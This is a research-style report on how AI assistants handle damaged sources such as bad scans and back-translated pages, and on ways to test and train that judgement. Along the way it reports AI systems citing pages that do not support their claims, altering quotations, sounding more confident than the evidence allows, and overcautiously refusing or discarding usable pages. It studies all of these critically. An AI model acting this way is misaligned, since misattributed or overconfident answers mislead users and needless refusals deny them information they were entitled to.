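| "It opened in 1898." | Memory of another bad copy | Yes | No | No |
| "It opened in 1893." | Memory | No | No | Yes |
| "A poor scan gives the year as 1898." | The scan | Yes | Yes | Yes |

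The first answer is wrong, though it would pass any test of citations. If the author is right 95% of the time and 20% of details are miscopied, as assumed earlier, about 24% of perfectly cited details would be false. The last answer is true because it is a claim about the copy.

Writing "a poor scan gives 1898" is honest only if the model relied on the scan for its answer. If it wrote 1898 from memory, the phrase misdescribes its evidence, and finding a better scan might not change its answer.

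### How often citations are unfaithful

Wallat and colleagues found that up to 57% of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on smaller models with tighter controls.

1. A model answers a question from five passages and ends every sentence with one citation.
2. The researchers copy four words from one of its sentences and add them to a passage it didn't cite for that sentence.
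3. The model answers again. If it now cites the altered passage for the same claim, the researchers count the citation as unfaithful.

In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon's summary, although the article about Ledger was still there.

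For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, this happened with 9–15% of the statements tested on three question sets based on Wikipedia, and with 3% on a set based on web pages. Three search agents that other teams trained from the same model by rewarding correct answers did about as badly.

The test mainly shows how easily a model cites a page whose wording matches its answer, which is indirect evidence about where the answer came from. The result still suggests a risk with damaged sources, though neither study tested for it. A model may take a fact from a garbled page and then cite a cleaner page because that page matches the answer's wording exactly. The reader would never learn that the fact came from a bad copy.

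### How well research agents cite

Research agents are assistants that run many searches and write a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models research questions and checked each citation. Software tested whether the link worked, and a judge model checked whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows six of the models.

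| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who only glances at the cited pages will therefore find nearly all of them convincing. The newer Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both scored lower on support than their predecessors.

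The figures in the last column are probably too harsh. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the software applied it to all the uncited sentences before it, including any it wasn't meant to cover. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites much better results from an earlier benchmark, where 78% of the citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of those from Claude with search supported their claims. The two tests also used different questions and models, so neither set of figures is a reliable estimate for the assistants of late 2026.

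More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate at which cited pages supported the claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the pages were still relevant. The researchers attribute the drop to information overload. A model that has read more may also make more specific claims, which are harder to support.

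Hirsch and colleagues studied three open-source systems and traced such mistakes to the agent that introduced them. In each system, searcher agents extract or summarize web pages, researcher agents write notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. For every unsupported sentence in the report, the team first checked whether it followed from the material the orchestrator had received, with the right citations. If it didn't, they attributed the mistake to the orchestrator. If it did, they repeated the check on the agent that had supplied the material.

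The cited sources supported 58.7% of the claims in reports from Nvidia's AI-Q, 28.5% in those from MS-Agent and 7.1% in those from TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator. About 31% of AI-Q's errors were statements that the agent's material didn't support. In the rest of its errors, the agent had a basis for the statement, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the material itself had no citation.

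The orchestrator's share needs careful reading because the method stops at the first agent that fails the check, so it can miss an earlier mistake in the same sentence. When the team sampled sentences from each agent separately, they found mistakes in 71% of the sentences from AI-Q's researcher agents and 31% of those from its orchestrator. Only 4% of extracts copied word for word from a single page had problems.

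The team therefore tried giving the orchestrator these extracts instead of the researchers' notes. In a separate trial, they told it not to use uncited information. Each change raised the share of supported claims from about 65% to 70%. With only 50 questions, the standard errors were three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

Each handoff between agents copies a damaged source again. A later agent can lose a searcher's note that a page is a poor scan as easily as it loses a citation, so the warning is probably safest inside the extract, beside the doubtful words.

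Giving the model more of each page also helps. Chaganti had a four-billion-parameter model write cited briefs on 63 research topics using papers found by a search. When the model saw 400 characters of each paper, the papers supported 45% of its cited claims. With 1,500 characters the share rose to 58%, and most of the gain came by 800 characters. This is compatible with the finding that more searching lowers support, because reading more of each page is different from reading more pages. A longer extract also helps when a page is damaged, because it may repeat a garbled name in its correct form or give a figure in words as well as digits.

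### Checking citations against the page image

*AtomCite* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that checks citations after a model has written its answer. The system works on scanned documents such as letters, forms and reports.

1. Software splits the answer into claims, each with the page it cites.
2. One model call checks the claim against the page's OCR text, and another checks it against the image of the page.
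3. If the page supports the claim, the citation stays. If a nearby page supports it instead, the system changes the page number. If neither does, it removes the claim.
4. If the text and the image flatly contradict each other, the system keeps the claim and flags it.

For milder disagreements between the text and the image, AtomCite uses the image, which was right in 77–87% of the cases where the researchers could tell. AtomCite was correct on 93–94% of 928 test citations, depending on which leading model it used.

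Versions that read only the OCR text rejected too many correct citations. Even the best accepted only 73–79% of them, compared with 90–91% for the full system. On a harder set of disputed citations that two people had confirmed as correct, the basic text-only version rejected 44–49%, while AtomCite rejected 5–12%. A checker that reads only the damaged text can therefore add to over-discounting by deleting true statements because the scanner missed a stamp or garbled a table.

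The image solves the problem for scans because it is closer to the original than the text is. A translated page includes nothing closer to the original, so if the translation gives the wrong year, AtomCite would approve a citation that repeats it. To catch the error, the checker would need the text in its original language.

### Audits by news organizations

In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested eight AI search tools for Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*. It gave them excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. An ordinary Google search found the original of every excerpt within its first three results. The AI tools often guessed when they didn't know, and some made up links or cited syndicated or copied versions of the articles. An assistant that links to a copy when the original is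 easy to find gains nothing and risks passing on any damage in the copy.

Later that year, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reported a much larger audit. Working with the EBU and the BBC, 22 public broadcasters put news questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found significant sourcing problems in 31%, such as claims that the cited page didn't support. The rate was 72% for Gemini and between 15% and 24% for the other three.

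Newer audits instead test whether assistants repeat false stories. Huo (2026), in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, reports a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard that used false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. But in the same month, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) got misinformation from several models when asking about fake content and false claims, even on subjects Full Fact had already written about. The results may differ simply because the two tests used different claims. Neither result shows how accurately assistants now quote their sources.

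### Quotations

The EBU's journalists also checked direct quotations. Of the 1,053 answers that contained quotations, 12% had significant errors in the quotations. The rate was 4% for Copilot and 20% for Gemini.

One error looks very much like the work of a spinning program. The BBC had quoted Sharon Graham, the leader of the Unite trade union, as saying that members "can't afford to have savage pay cuts" of up to £8,000. Perplexity kept the figure but quoted her as saying that they "cannot withstand drastic pay reductions". The meaning is close, but she said "savage", not "drastic". In another answer, Perplexity changed the meaning of a European Parliament statement about the criteria for joining the EU, replacing "are not up for negotiation" with "remain unmet".

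The assistants made those changes to undamaged sources. The wording of a damaged source may already be wrong before an assistant quotes it, and the right way to handle an error depends on what caused it.

| Quotation | Route to the page | How to present it |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | The page has it in the language the speaker used | Quotation marks, leaving out or marking any word the scan may have garbled |
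| Translated | Someone or something translated it once | Quotation marks if the translation is good, with a note that it is a translation |
| Back-translated | It went into another language and returned | No quotation marks, only the gist |

A back-translated quotation can look normal, so to tell it from the speaker's original words, an assistant needs to know what language the speaker used and where the page came from. If a page translated from Chinese into English quotes someone who spoke in English, the quotation is back-translated unless the translator looked up the original words.

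Mark Twain turned this problem into a joke. A French magazine had published a translation of "The Celebrated Jumping Frog of Calaveras County", his story about a man who bets on a frog. In 1875 Twain published his own translation of the French version back into English, keeping the French word order and grammar. In the original, a stranger looks over the frog and remarks:

> "I don't see no p'ints about that frog that's any better'n any other frog."

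In Twain's retranslation this becomes:

> "I no saw not that that frog had nothing of better than each frog."

The stranger is still unimpressed by the frog, so the gist survives, but the dialect and the word "p'ints" are gone and the tense has changed. Twain was being literal on purpose, so the example is little evidence of how well translators work.

A modern program would more likely return something like "I don't see what makes that frog better than any other." Nobody would mistake Twain's version for what the stranger said. The smooth version has lost just as much of his voice but looks authentic, so it is more dangerous to someone looking for a quotation.

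### What newsrooms and courts require

Under the Reuters *Handbook of Journalism*, reporters may translate quotations, and should do so idiomatically and in the tone of the original. But the handbook warns against translating an already translated quotation back into the speaker's language. If a French politician gives an interview to an American newspaper, a translation of the printed words back into French will almost certainly be wrong. Reuters recommends using fewer direct quotations and more reported speech in such cases, which protects the speaker from having to answer for a translator's words.

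The BBC and EBU's guidance for AI developers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), sets a different standard, under which quotations, whole or partial, should exactly match the words in the cited source. This protects the publisher from false attribution and lets readers check the quotation by searching the page. The standard works well when the page is sound, but an assistant that follows it on a back-translated page could still misquote the speaker, so the assistant needs to follow the Reuters rule as well.

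Courts also consider who suffers if the translation is wrong. In *United States v. Cruz-Zamora* (2018), a Kansas state trooper used Google Translate to ask a driver who spoke little English for permission to search his car, then found drugs in it. The program translated "Can I search the car?" as "¿Puedo buscar el auto?", which is closer to "Can I look for the car?" The federal judge excluded the drugs from evidence because the government hadn't shown that the driver understood the request and freely agreed to it.

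Machine translation can still have value as evidence under the ruling, but the side that relies on it bears the burden of proof. This protects a person who could lose his liberty over one badly chosen verb. An assistant can apply the same idea by requiring better evidence when a mistake would do more harm. A rough translation is good enough for telling a user what a town council discussed, but not for telling a user that a named councillor admitted to fraud.

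### A worked answer

Suppose a user asks how much Harlow Marine, an invented British shipping company, will spend on its new port, and what the company has said about it. The only page the assistant can find is in clumsy English and credits a Chinese news site:

> "The finance director of Harlow Marine, Margaret Wudehaosi, on March 4 announced that the enterprise will invest 30 billion US dollars to construct a new port. 'We will not put all the ships into one harbor,' she emphasized."

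She presumably spoke in English, so the whole passage was translated into Chinese and back. The assistant can go through it one detail at a time.

| Detail | Main risk | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| The company plans a new port | Low, since the whole article is about it | State it |
| The finance director announced it on 4 March | Low, because the month is in words | State it |
| The company doesn't want to depend on one port | The idiom may have changed, but probably not its point | Attribute it to her in reported speech |
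| $30 billion | Easily wrong by a factor of ten | Attribute it to the translated report and mark it as uncertain |
| "Wudehaosi" | A Chinese spelling of an English name by sound | Leave it out and use her job title |
| The words in quotation marks | Back-translated | Leave them out |

The sum is the hardest part. In Chinese, $3 billion is "30 *yi*", which a poor translation program can turn into "30 billion". For large sums, Tang and colleagues measured average error rates of 18% when translating into Chinese and 22% into English. At those rates, if every error swaps these two figures, a report by a 95% reliable author is evidence for $30 billion over $3 billion by only about 2 to 1. A good current translator would make such errors less often, but the clumsy English suggests that the site didn't use one. If the company's accounts show annual revenue of $4 billion, the smaller figure may well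 be more likely.

The name might be "Woodhouse". That guess is a good search term for finding the original announcement, but the answer doesn't need it, because the job title already identifies her. The finished answer could read:

> "Harlow Marine's finance director announced on 4 March that the company plans to build a new port. The plan suggests that the company doesn't want to depend on a single port. A machine-translated report puts the cost at $30 billion, but this may be a mistranslation of $3 billion."

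The link should follow "$30 billion", because that figure appears on the page. The word "may" shows that "$3 billion" is the assistant's inference. If the assistant also used the company's accounts, it should cite them separately.

A careless assistant would write that Margaret Wudehaosi announced a $30 billion investment and said, "We will not put all the ships into one harbor." The page supports every word, so the answer would get full marks for citation support and exact quotation. But suppose the original turns up, and it gives her name as Margaret Woodhouse, the cost as $3 billion and her words as "We're not betting the company on one port." The careless answer would then have the name, the sum and the quotation wrong. Nothing in the careful answer would need to be withdrawn, and it already included $3 billion as a possible figure.

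An overcautious assistant would have discarded the page and replied that it had found no reliable information, so the user would not have learned that the port was planned.

### Do caveats make answers useless?

If each detail on a damaged page has a 5% chance of being wrong, an assistant that adds a warning to all of them gives 19 needless warnings for every useful one, and readers will soon stop noticing the warnings. If it warns only about details with a 30% chance of being wrong, it gives just over two needless warnings for each useful one.

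The assistant had six details to deal with in the Harlow Marine answer and used one caveat. It left out the surname and the exact words because readers don't miss a doubtful detail that the answer doesn't need. The caveat, "This may be a mistranslation of $3 billion," identifies the likely error. This gives the user something to check, unlike "this source may contain errors," which applies to every page on the web.

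Flags can be rare even in a system designed to favor them over deletion. In Qian and colleagues' main test, AtomCite left at most 13 of 928 citations without a usable verdict, nearly always because it had flagged an inconsistency. The test used English business and legal documents with page images available, so an assistant reading translated web pages would probably need to flag more.

The warnings need to be in the answer itself, because most people never see the cited page. Reeves (2026) reports in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. The assistants in EBU's audit declined to answer only 0.5% of the questions, and the journalists often complained that their tone was more confident than the evidence justified. None of these studies tested how readers respond to a short, specific caveat,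 so its benefit is still partly an assumption.

An assistant can sometimes avoid the need for a caveat by being less specific. "Harlow Marine plans to spend billions of dollars on a new port" is true whether the figure is $3 billion or $30 billion. That is enough for a user who only wants to know what the company is doing, or who is listening to a spoken answer. A user deciding whether to buy the company's shares needs both the number and the caveat.

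## How can this judgement be tested?

A fair test of how a model judges damaged sources needs pages with only surface damage, pages with only content damage, and pages with both. If every page in the test were false, a model that distrusts everything would get an excellent score.

### Four versions of each document

The four Harlow Ferry sentences are a small version of such a test. One is sound, one has only surface damage, one has only content damage and one has both. A full test could apply the same scheme to at least 50 longer documents.

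1. Write or choose a document and list its details in an answer key.
2. Add surface damage, such as misread letters in ordinary words and clumsy word order, without touching the listed details.
3. Go back to the original and change one listed detail to a plausible wrong value, leaving the wording alone.
4. Apply both changes to produce the fourth version.
5. Check every version against the key. Discard any in which the planned change is missing or something else has changed.
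6. Ask the same questions about each version, each time in a new conversation.

The changed detail should be a year in some tests and a large sum, a name, a quotation, a "not" or a statement of who did what in others. A model that correctly treats a translated sum as unreliable may make the mistake of treating a phone number the same way.

The test should include both questions that depend on the changed detail and questions that don't. If the page gives the wrong year and the user asks what the bridge cost, the model's answer should hardly change. A model that refuses to give the cost is doubting the whole page because of one detail.

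In half the runs, the search tool should be able to find a clean copy, to test whether the assistant looks for one. In the other half, the assistant should have only the damaged page to work from. Four versions, six kinds of detail, two kinds of question and two search conditions make 96 combinations, so 50 documents would give 4,800 answers per model.

Some errors are impossible to detect. If a page reads smoothly but wrongly gives 1898, and no other copy exists, a model that repeats 1898 hasn't judged badly, but it can still be too confident. If a fifth of the machine-translated pages in the test contain a wrong sum, and the model has seen enough examples to learn this, it should be about 80% sure of a sum on such a page. Other test documents should contain a clue that lets a careful reader find the error, such as a total written in words as well as digits.

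### What to count

| Measure | Which questions | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Those about a changed detail | The answer repeats the wrong value |
| Flagging | Those about a changed detail | The answer says that this value is doubtful |
| Correction | Those about a changed detail, where a clue or clean copy exists | The answer gives the original value |
| Abstention | All, reported separately for each version | The model declines to answer |
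| Over-discounting | Those the model answers correctly from the sound version | With surface damage only, the model abstains, flags the detail or gives a different answer |

One answer can count in several rows. For example, "A poor scan gives 1898, which may be a misreading" counts as both adopting the wrong year and flagging it, and it may be the best answer available. The last row is there to detect a model that gets a perfect flagging score by flagging everything.

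Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly from sound pages, but only 72 of those 90 when the same pages have surface damage. It now misses 18 of the 90, so its over-discounting rate is 20%. Some of those failures may come from misreading rather than distrust, so testers should also ask the model what is written on the page. If it can report that the date on the page is 1893 but won't use that date in its answer, it can read the page but doesn't trust it.

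Simple text matching is a poor way to grade the answers. *NOVA* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study of confidence in RAG, counted an answer as correct if it contained the right answer anywhere. Under that rule, "It opened in 1898, not 1893" would pass when the correct year is 1893.

A language model can grade more flexibly, but it also makes mistakes. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation of reports based on news in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. People who could read each language judged whether the cited articles supported the reports. When GPT-5 Mini judged a balanced sample of 1,000 of the same cases, its precision and recall were both about 0.81. A judge that was wrong about 19% of the time, on good and bad answers alike, would measure a true adoption rate of 5% as about 22%. People should therefore check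 a sample of the grades, especially when the errors being counted are rare.

### Scoring confidence one detail at a time

The Brier score measures how well stated confidence matches the facts. For each detail, take the confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and subtract the outcome, which is 1 if the detail is right and 0 if it is wrong. Square the result, then average over all the details:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

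Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and a model that says "50%" every time scores 0.25.

Suppose three models read the sentence "Harlow Ferry's bridge opened on 14 May 1898, at a cost of £48,000." The sentence reads smoothly, and everything in it is right except the year.

| Detail | Outcome | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harlow Ferry | 1 | 100% | 75% | 95% |
| 14 May | 1 | 100% | 75% | 90% |
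| 1898 | 0 | 100% | 75% | 40% |
| £48,000 | 1 | 100% | 75% | 80% |
| **Brier score** | | **0.25** | **0.19** | **0.05** |

Model A treats every detail as reliable and scores no better than a model that always outputs 50%. Model B's confidence reflects roughly how many details are wrong, but not which ones. Model C assigns lower confidence to the details that are wrong.

Because the errors are squared, a model gets the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting its actual confidence. If a year has an 80% chance of being right, the expected score is 0.16 for a model that reports 80%, 0.20 for one that reports 100%, and 0.25 for one that reports 50%.

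A single confidence figure for the whole answer would not distinguish B from C. The sentence as a whole is wrong, so any model with low confidence in it would score well, even one that doubted the place name and trusted the year. A model that over-discounted by doubting every damaged page would also score well.

Researchers often use another measure, expected calibration error, which groups answers by stated confidence, usually into ten bands, and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band. Model B would get zero, a perfect score, because its stated confidence was 75% and it was right three times out of four. Calibration error is useful for finding general overconfidence, but it can't show whether a model is less confident about the details that are more likely to be wrong.

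Liu and colleagues showed that confidence needs to be scored separately. They gave four small open models three retrieved Wikipedia passages per question, and the average calibration error was above 0.4 for every model. They then gave two of the models a correct passage with and without two false ones. The false passages made calibration much worse, but stated confidence stayed about the same. Adding irrelevant passages to the correct one raised stated confidence.

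### A test that needed a second attempt

The first version of an experiment in *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) had flaws that other tests could easily repeat. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered factual questions from three retrieved passages. Fasolino made some of the passages false with simple rules that swapped a name, changed a number or inserted a "not".

The first version was supposed to compare zero, one, two and three false passages, but a line of code always requested at least one, so even the baseline included a false passage. The error showed in the model's answers, some of which placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid. The model answered 115 of 147 questions correctly from untouched passages but only 102 in the supposed baseline, a gap that a reviewer thought was too large to be chance.

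In the second version, the software checked that the two prompts were identical whenever it requested no edits. The model then got 115 right in one set of runs and 114 in the other.

The rules had also failed to make many of the edits. A rule that changes numbers can't alter a passage that has none. In trials meant to alter all three passages, the number rule changed all three only 6% of the time, compared with 29% for the name rule and 37% for the "not" rule. The first version had ranked the three kinds of edit by how much harm they did, but Fasolino withdrew that ranking because the rules had corrupted the passages to different extents.

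The second version scored the results by how many passages had actually changed. An answer counts as spoiled if it was right with clean passages but wrong or missing after they changed.

| Passages changed | Runs | Answers spoiled | Wrong value repeated | Model declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 418 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 511 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 289 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
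| 3 | 105 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

With three false passages, the model declined to answer in most runs and repeated the wrong value in about one in seven, so the 72.0% does not measure how often it repeated a falsehood.

Declining to commit to an answer wasn't a sign that the model had noticed the error. Of the answers that repeated a corrupted value, 57.6% also declined to commit, typically by quoting the value and then saying that the passages didn't contain enough information. The model also declined in all 147 runs with true but irrelevant passages. A test that counted every refusal as resistance to false information would greatly overstate that resistance.

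The model repeated edits that swapped names or numbers 15.2% of the time, but edits that inserted a negation only 1.1% of the time. The second figure is a minimum, because the software searched only for explicit negative words and could miss denials phrased another way.

In the second version, the rows of the table still contain different mixtures of questions, because some passages had nothing for the rules to edit. The model declined 31.3% of the time in the row with no changed passages, but only 12.2% of the time when all the questions came with clean passages. Part of the rise between one and three changed passages may therefore come from differences in the questions. A better design would use only documents in which every planned edit is possible and choose among the edits at random.

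The study is also small, with 37 different questions and one model, compressed to run on a laptop. Given the margin of error, the 72.0% could be anywhere from about 52% to 92%. Fasolino wrote ten of the passages, and nobody checked the automatic grading by hand. The prompt also restricted the model to the passages, so it couldn't draw on its training for answers. The effect may differ considerably in size for a leading model with a normal prompt.

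### MIRAGE's four kinds of false passage

*MIRAGE* (Eletter, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) offers a larger set of false passages and a method for filtering them out. GPT-4o mini rewrote real web passages to include at least one error while staying fluent and on topic. It had to keep at least half of the original words and write in a neutral tone. These are good rules for damaging a passage's content without damaging its surface.

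| Type | Instruction | Example of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Unambiguous | Change one checkable fact | The International Criminal Court moves from The Hague to Geneva |
| Conflicting | Contradict a key fact | The signing of the UN Charter moves from San Francisco in 1945 to Los Angeles in 1950 |
| Misleading | Keep some truths but select or frame them so that readers reach a wrong conclusion | The hacker Kevin Mitnick's five years in prison for fraud and illegal interception become three for theft and trespassing |
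| Fabricated | Invent plausible particulars | The America's Cup trophy becomes the "Silver Cup", introduced in 1820 |

The Mitnick passage was supposed to mislead without inventing new facts, but it states false ones. A researcher who used it to measure how models handle slanted but accurate text would instead be measuring how they handle false claims. As with Fasolino's edits, the label describes what the researchers asked for, so somebody has to check that the text matches it.

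GPT-4o mini answered four sets of questions, with 20 passages per question. Its average factual accuracy score was 85 when all the passages were sound, 54 when half were false and 40 when all were false. It scored 76 without any passages, so adding them lowered its score even when half were sound.

The filter compares sentences from different passages and keeps those that fit together. If too many conflict or too few websites remain, it prompts the model to ignore the passages and answer from memory. This raised the score to 83 with half the passages false and to 78 with all of them false. But the filter also over-discounted, rejecting 12.8% of the sets in which every passage was sound. This does little harm when the model can score 76 from memory, but if the question were about an obscure bridge, the model could be unable to answer without the passages.

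GPT-4o mini rewrote each passage separately, so the false versions were unlikely to agree with one another, as in the main tests of RA-RAG. Eletter and colleagues acknowledge that the filter could treat misinformation as trustworthy if several sources repeat it.

### Memory, generators and answer formats

A test built on famous facts partly measures the model's memory. Fasolino's model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly with no passages and 77.6% with clean passages, although the instructions in the two conditions had to differ. Every test should include a run without documents to show what the model already knows.

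Another remedy is to invent the facts. *SynthWorlds* (2025) builds two parallel collections of documents, one about real people and places and one that replaces their names with invented ones, so that memorized facts don't help with the second. Using both is better than using only the invented set, because background knowledge is a legitimate way to catch errors. A model that knows where the Eiffel Tower is should doubt a page that puts it in Madrid. The difference in a model's performance between the two sets shows how much it depends on such knowledge.

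When one language model writes all the damaged text, the errors can reflect that model's habits. Yang and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to write every damaged article in *RAGSTRESS*, and two of the five models they tested were also Claude models. Opus 4.6 might therefore have spotted Haiku's errors unusually easily, though Sonnet 4 evidently didn't. The simplest check is to repeat part of the test using errors written by a different model. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), which adds false assumptions to users' questions, takes a similar precaution by using Qwen3-32B to write the training examples and GPT-4o to write the test.

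Multiple-choice questions are easy to grade but unsuitable for testing this judgement. They include the correct value among the options, and a guess between four options is right a quarter of the time. The software in *RAGSTRESS* kept only the letter from each answer, so a model that chose C and added that the page looked unreliable got no credit for the warning. Open questions let the model flag a detail, correct it or decline to answer.

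### Real damage

Artificial errors may differ from the ones assistants encounter. *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (2017) trained translation models on artificial spelling errors and found that none of the models translated text with real errors well. The artificial errors included no misspellings based on sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and no missing letters, though each kind made up a third of a sample of about 40 real German errors.

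Better imitations of real errors helped somewhat. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (2019) added and deleted letters as well as swapping them. This recovered from 20% (Czech) to 50% (German) of the lost translation quality, but made no clear difference on another collection of messy text. Both studies concern typing errors and much older models, but they still give a reason to doubt that a good score on artificially damaged text will carry over to real scans and translations.

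*MultiOCR-QA* (Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues, 2025) uses real scanning errors. It contains about 60,000 questions on old books and newspapers in English, French and German, with both the raw OCR text and a corrected version of each passage. Qwen2.5 72B's responses contained the correct answer 60% of the time with corrected English text and 54% with raw text. In French, the figures were 58% and 46%.

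In German they were 16% and 7%, but those results mean little. The supposedly corrected German text was itself full of errors, so native speakers gave the reference answers an average of 1.6 out of 5 for correctness. The English results have a milder problem. GPT-3.5 had corrected the collection that supplied 10,000 of the 10,875 questions, so scores on those questions partly measure agreement with GPT-3.5's guesses.

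For 513 English questions with hand-corrected text, Piryani and colleagues also had a model correct the scan before answering. The share of answers that exactly matched the reference answer rose from 9.4% to 12.3%, but the share that contained the reference answer fell from 46.2% to 43.1%. They recommend correcting first, although only some of their measures support this.

Real documents can also contain errors that nobody has listed. Thellmann and colleagues found this problem in SPAN-ACES, a collection of translations with one planted error each. Many had other errors too, so a model that correctly pointed one out lost marks. The team moved each planted error into a good human translation and discarded unclear cases, leaving 1,407 items. But even human translations need checking. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) reports that a human translator had turned "Tuesday" into "Thursday" in a professionally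 used math test. Most models worked out the intended day and solved the problem, which the test proposed here would count as a correction.

*MultiOCR-QA* doesn't separate surface damage from content damage. *OCR Hinders RAG* (2024) comes closer, since it distinguishes errors of meaning from errors of formatting and varies the amount of each. But the pairs in *MultiOCR-QA* could be sorted by type of damage with little extra work. Questions where the raw text garbles a passage but leaves the answer intact test whether a model discounts the source too much, while those where the answer has changed into another plausible value test whether the model adopts the error.

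The same approach would work for translations. Designers could run clean documents with known facts through several translation programs, old and new, and use the answer key to sort the results into the four groups. They couldn't choose which details went wrong, so they would need many documents to get enough wrong years or reversed roles. But the errors would follow the patterns of real translation programs, such as sums of money that are all ten times too small.

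## How can this judgement be trained?

Suppose a badly scanned report names the engineer of the Harlow Ferry bridge as "J. Bames". Scanners often read "rn" as "m", so the name is probably Barnes, but it could also be Eames. A model that puts the chance of Barnes at 60% should answer "Barnes" and say that the reading is uncertain. The usual way of training models to reason gives them no incentive to add the warning.

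### Why models learn to guess

In reinforcement learning, a model produces several answers to a question, software scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the correct answer is known, the score is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. If "Barnes" has a 60% chance of being right, it scores 0.6 on average, while "I don't know" scores 0. Even a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right averages 0.1. "Certainly Barnes" and "probably Barnes" get the same score, so the model isn't penalized for always sounding certain.

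Public tests often have the same flaw. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that most benchmarks and reward models penalize abstention. Even WildBench, which gives partial credit, can rank "I don't know" below a fair answer with a few invented details.

One remedy is to take points away for wrong answers. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes such a rule from Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1, no answer earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −t/(1 − t), where t is the confidence below which the model should abstain. If t is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering "Barnes" with 0.6 confidence earns an average of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, and the model should decline. But then the user never hears the name Barnes, which would have been a good lead.

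### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead have the model state an answer and a confidence, q, between 0 and 1. Their method is called RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Its reward is one point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score:

reward = outcome − (q − outcome)²

A right answer (outcome 1) therefore earns 1 − (1 − q)², and a wrong one (outcome 0) earns −q². If the answer has probability p of being right, the average is:

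p[1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p)q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero when q equals p and lowers the reward otherwise. The model therefore does best by stating its true chance of being right, which earns p². For "Barnes", p is 0.6.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.24 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.24 |

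This reward penalizes too much doubt exactly as much as too much confidence, so it discourages over-discounting as well as gullibility. The model also earns more by choosing the likelier reading, because an honest answer with probability p of being right earns p². If "Eames" has a 30% chance of being right, giving that answer honestly earns only 0.09.

The model doesn't need to be given p. If it gives a confidence of 60% on thousands of questions and is right on 80% of them, higher figures will score better, and training will push it towards them.

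The point for correctness is essential because the Brier penalty alone would favor a deliberately absurd answer with zero confidence, which loses nothing, over an honest "Barnes, 60%", which loses 0.24 on average.

### What happened in the experiments

Damani and colleagues trained the small model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset where each answer depends on two Wikipedia passages. They removed one of the two passages from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had too little evidence.

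| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correct answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correct answers was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 0.37, which means it gave nearly every answer a confidence of about 100%. RLCR almost eliminated this error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. On math problems, it cut the error from 0.26 to 0.10.

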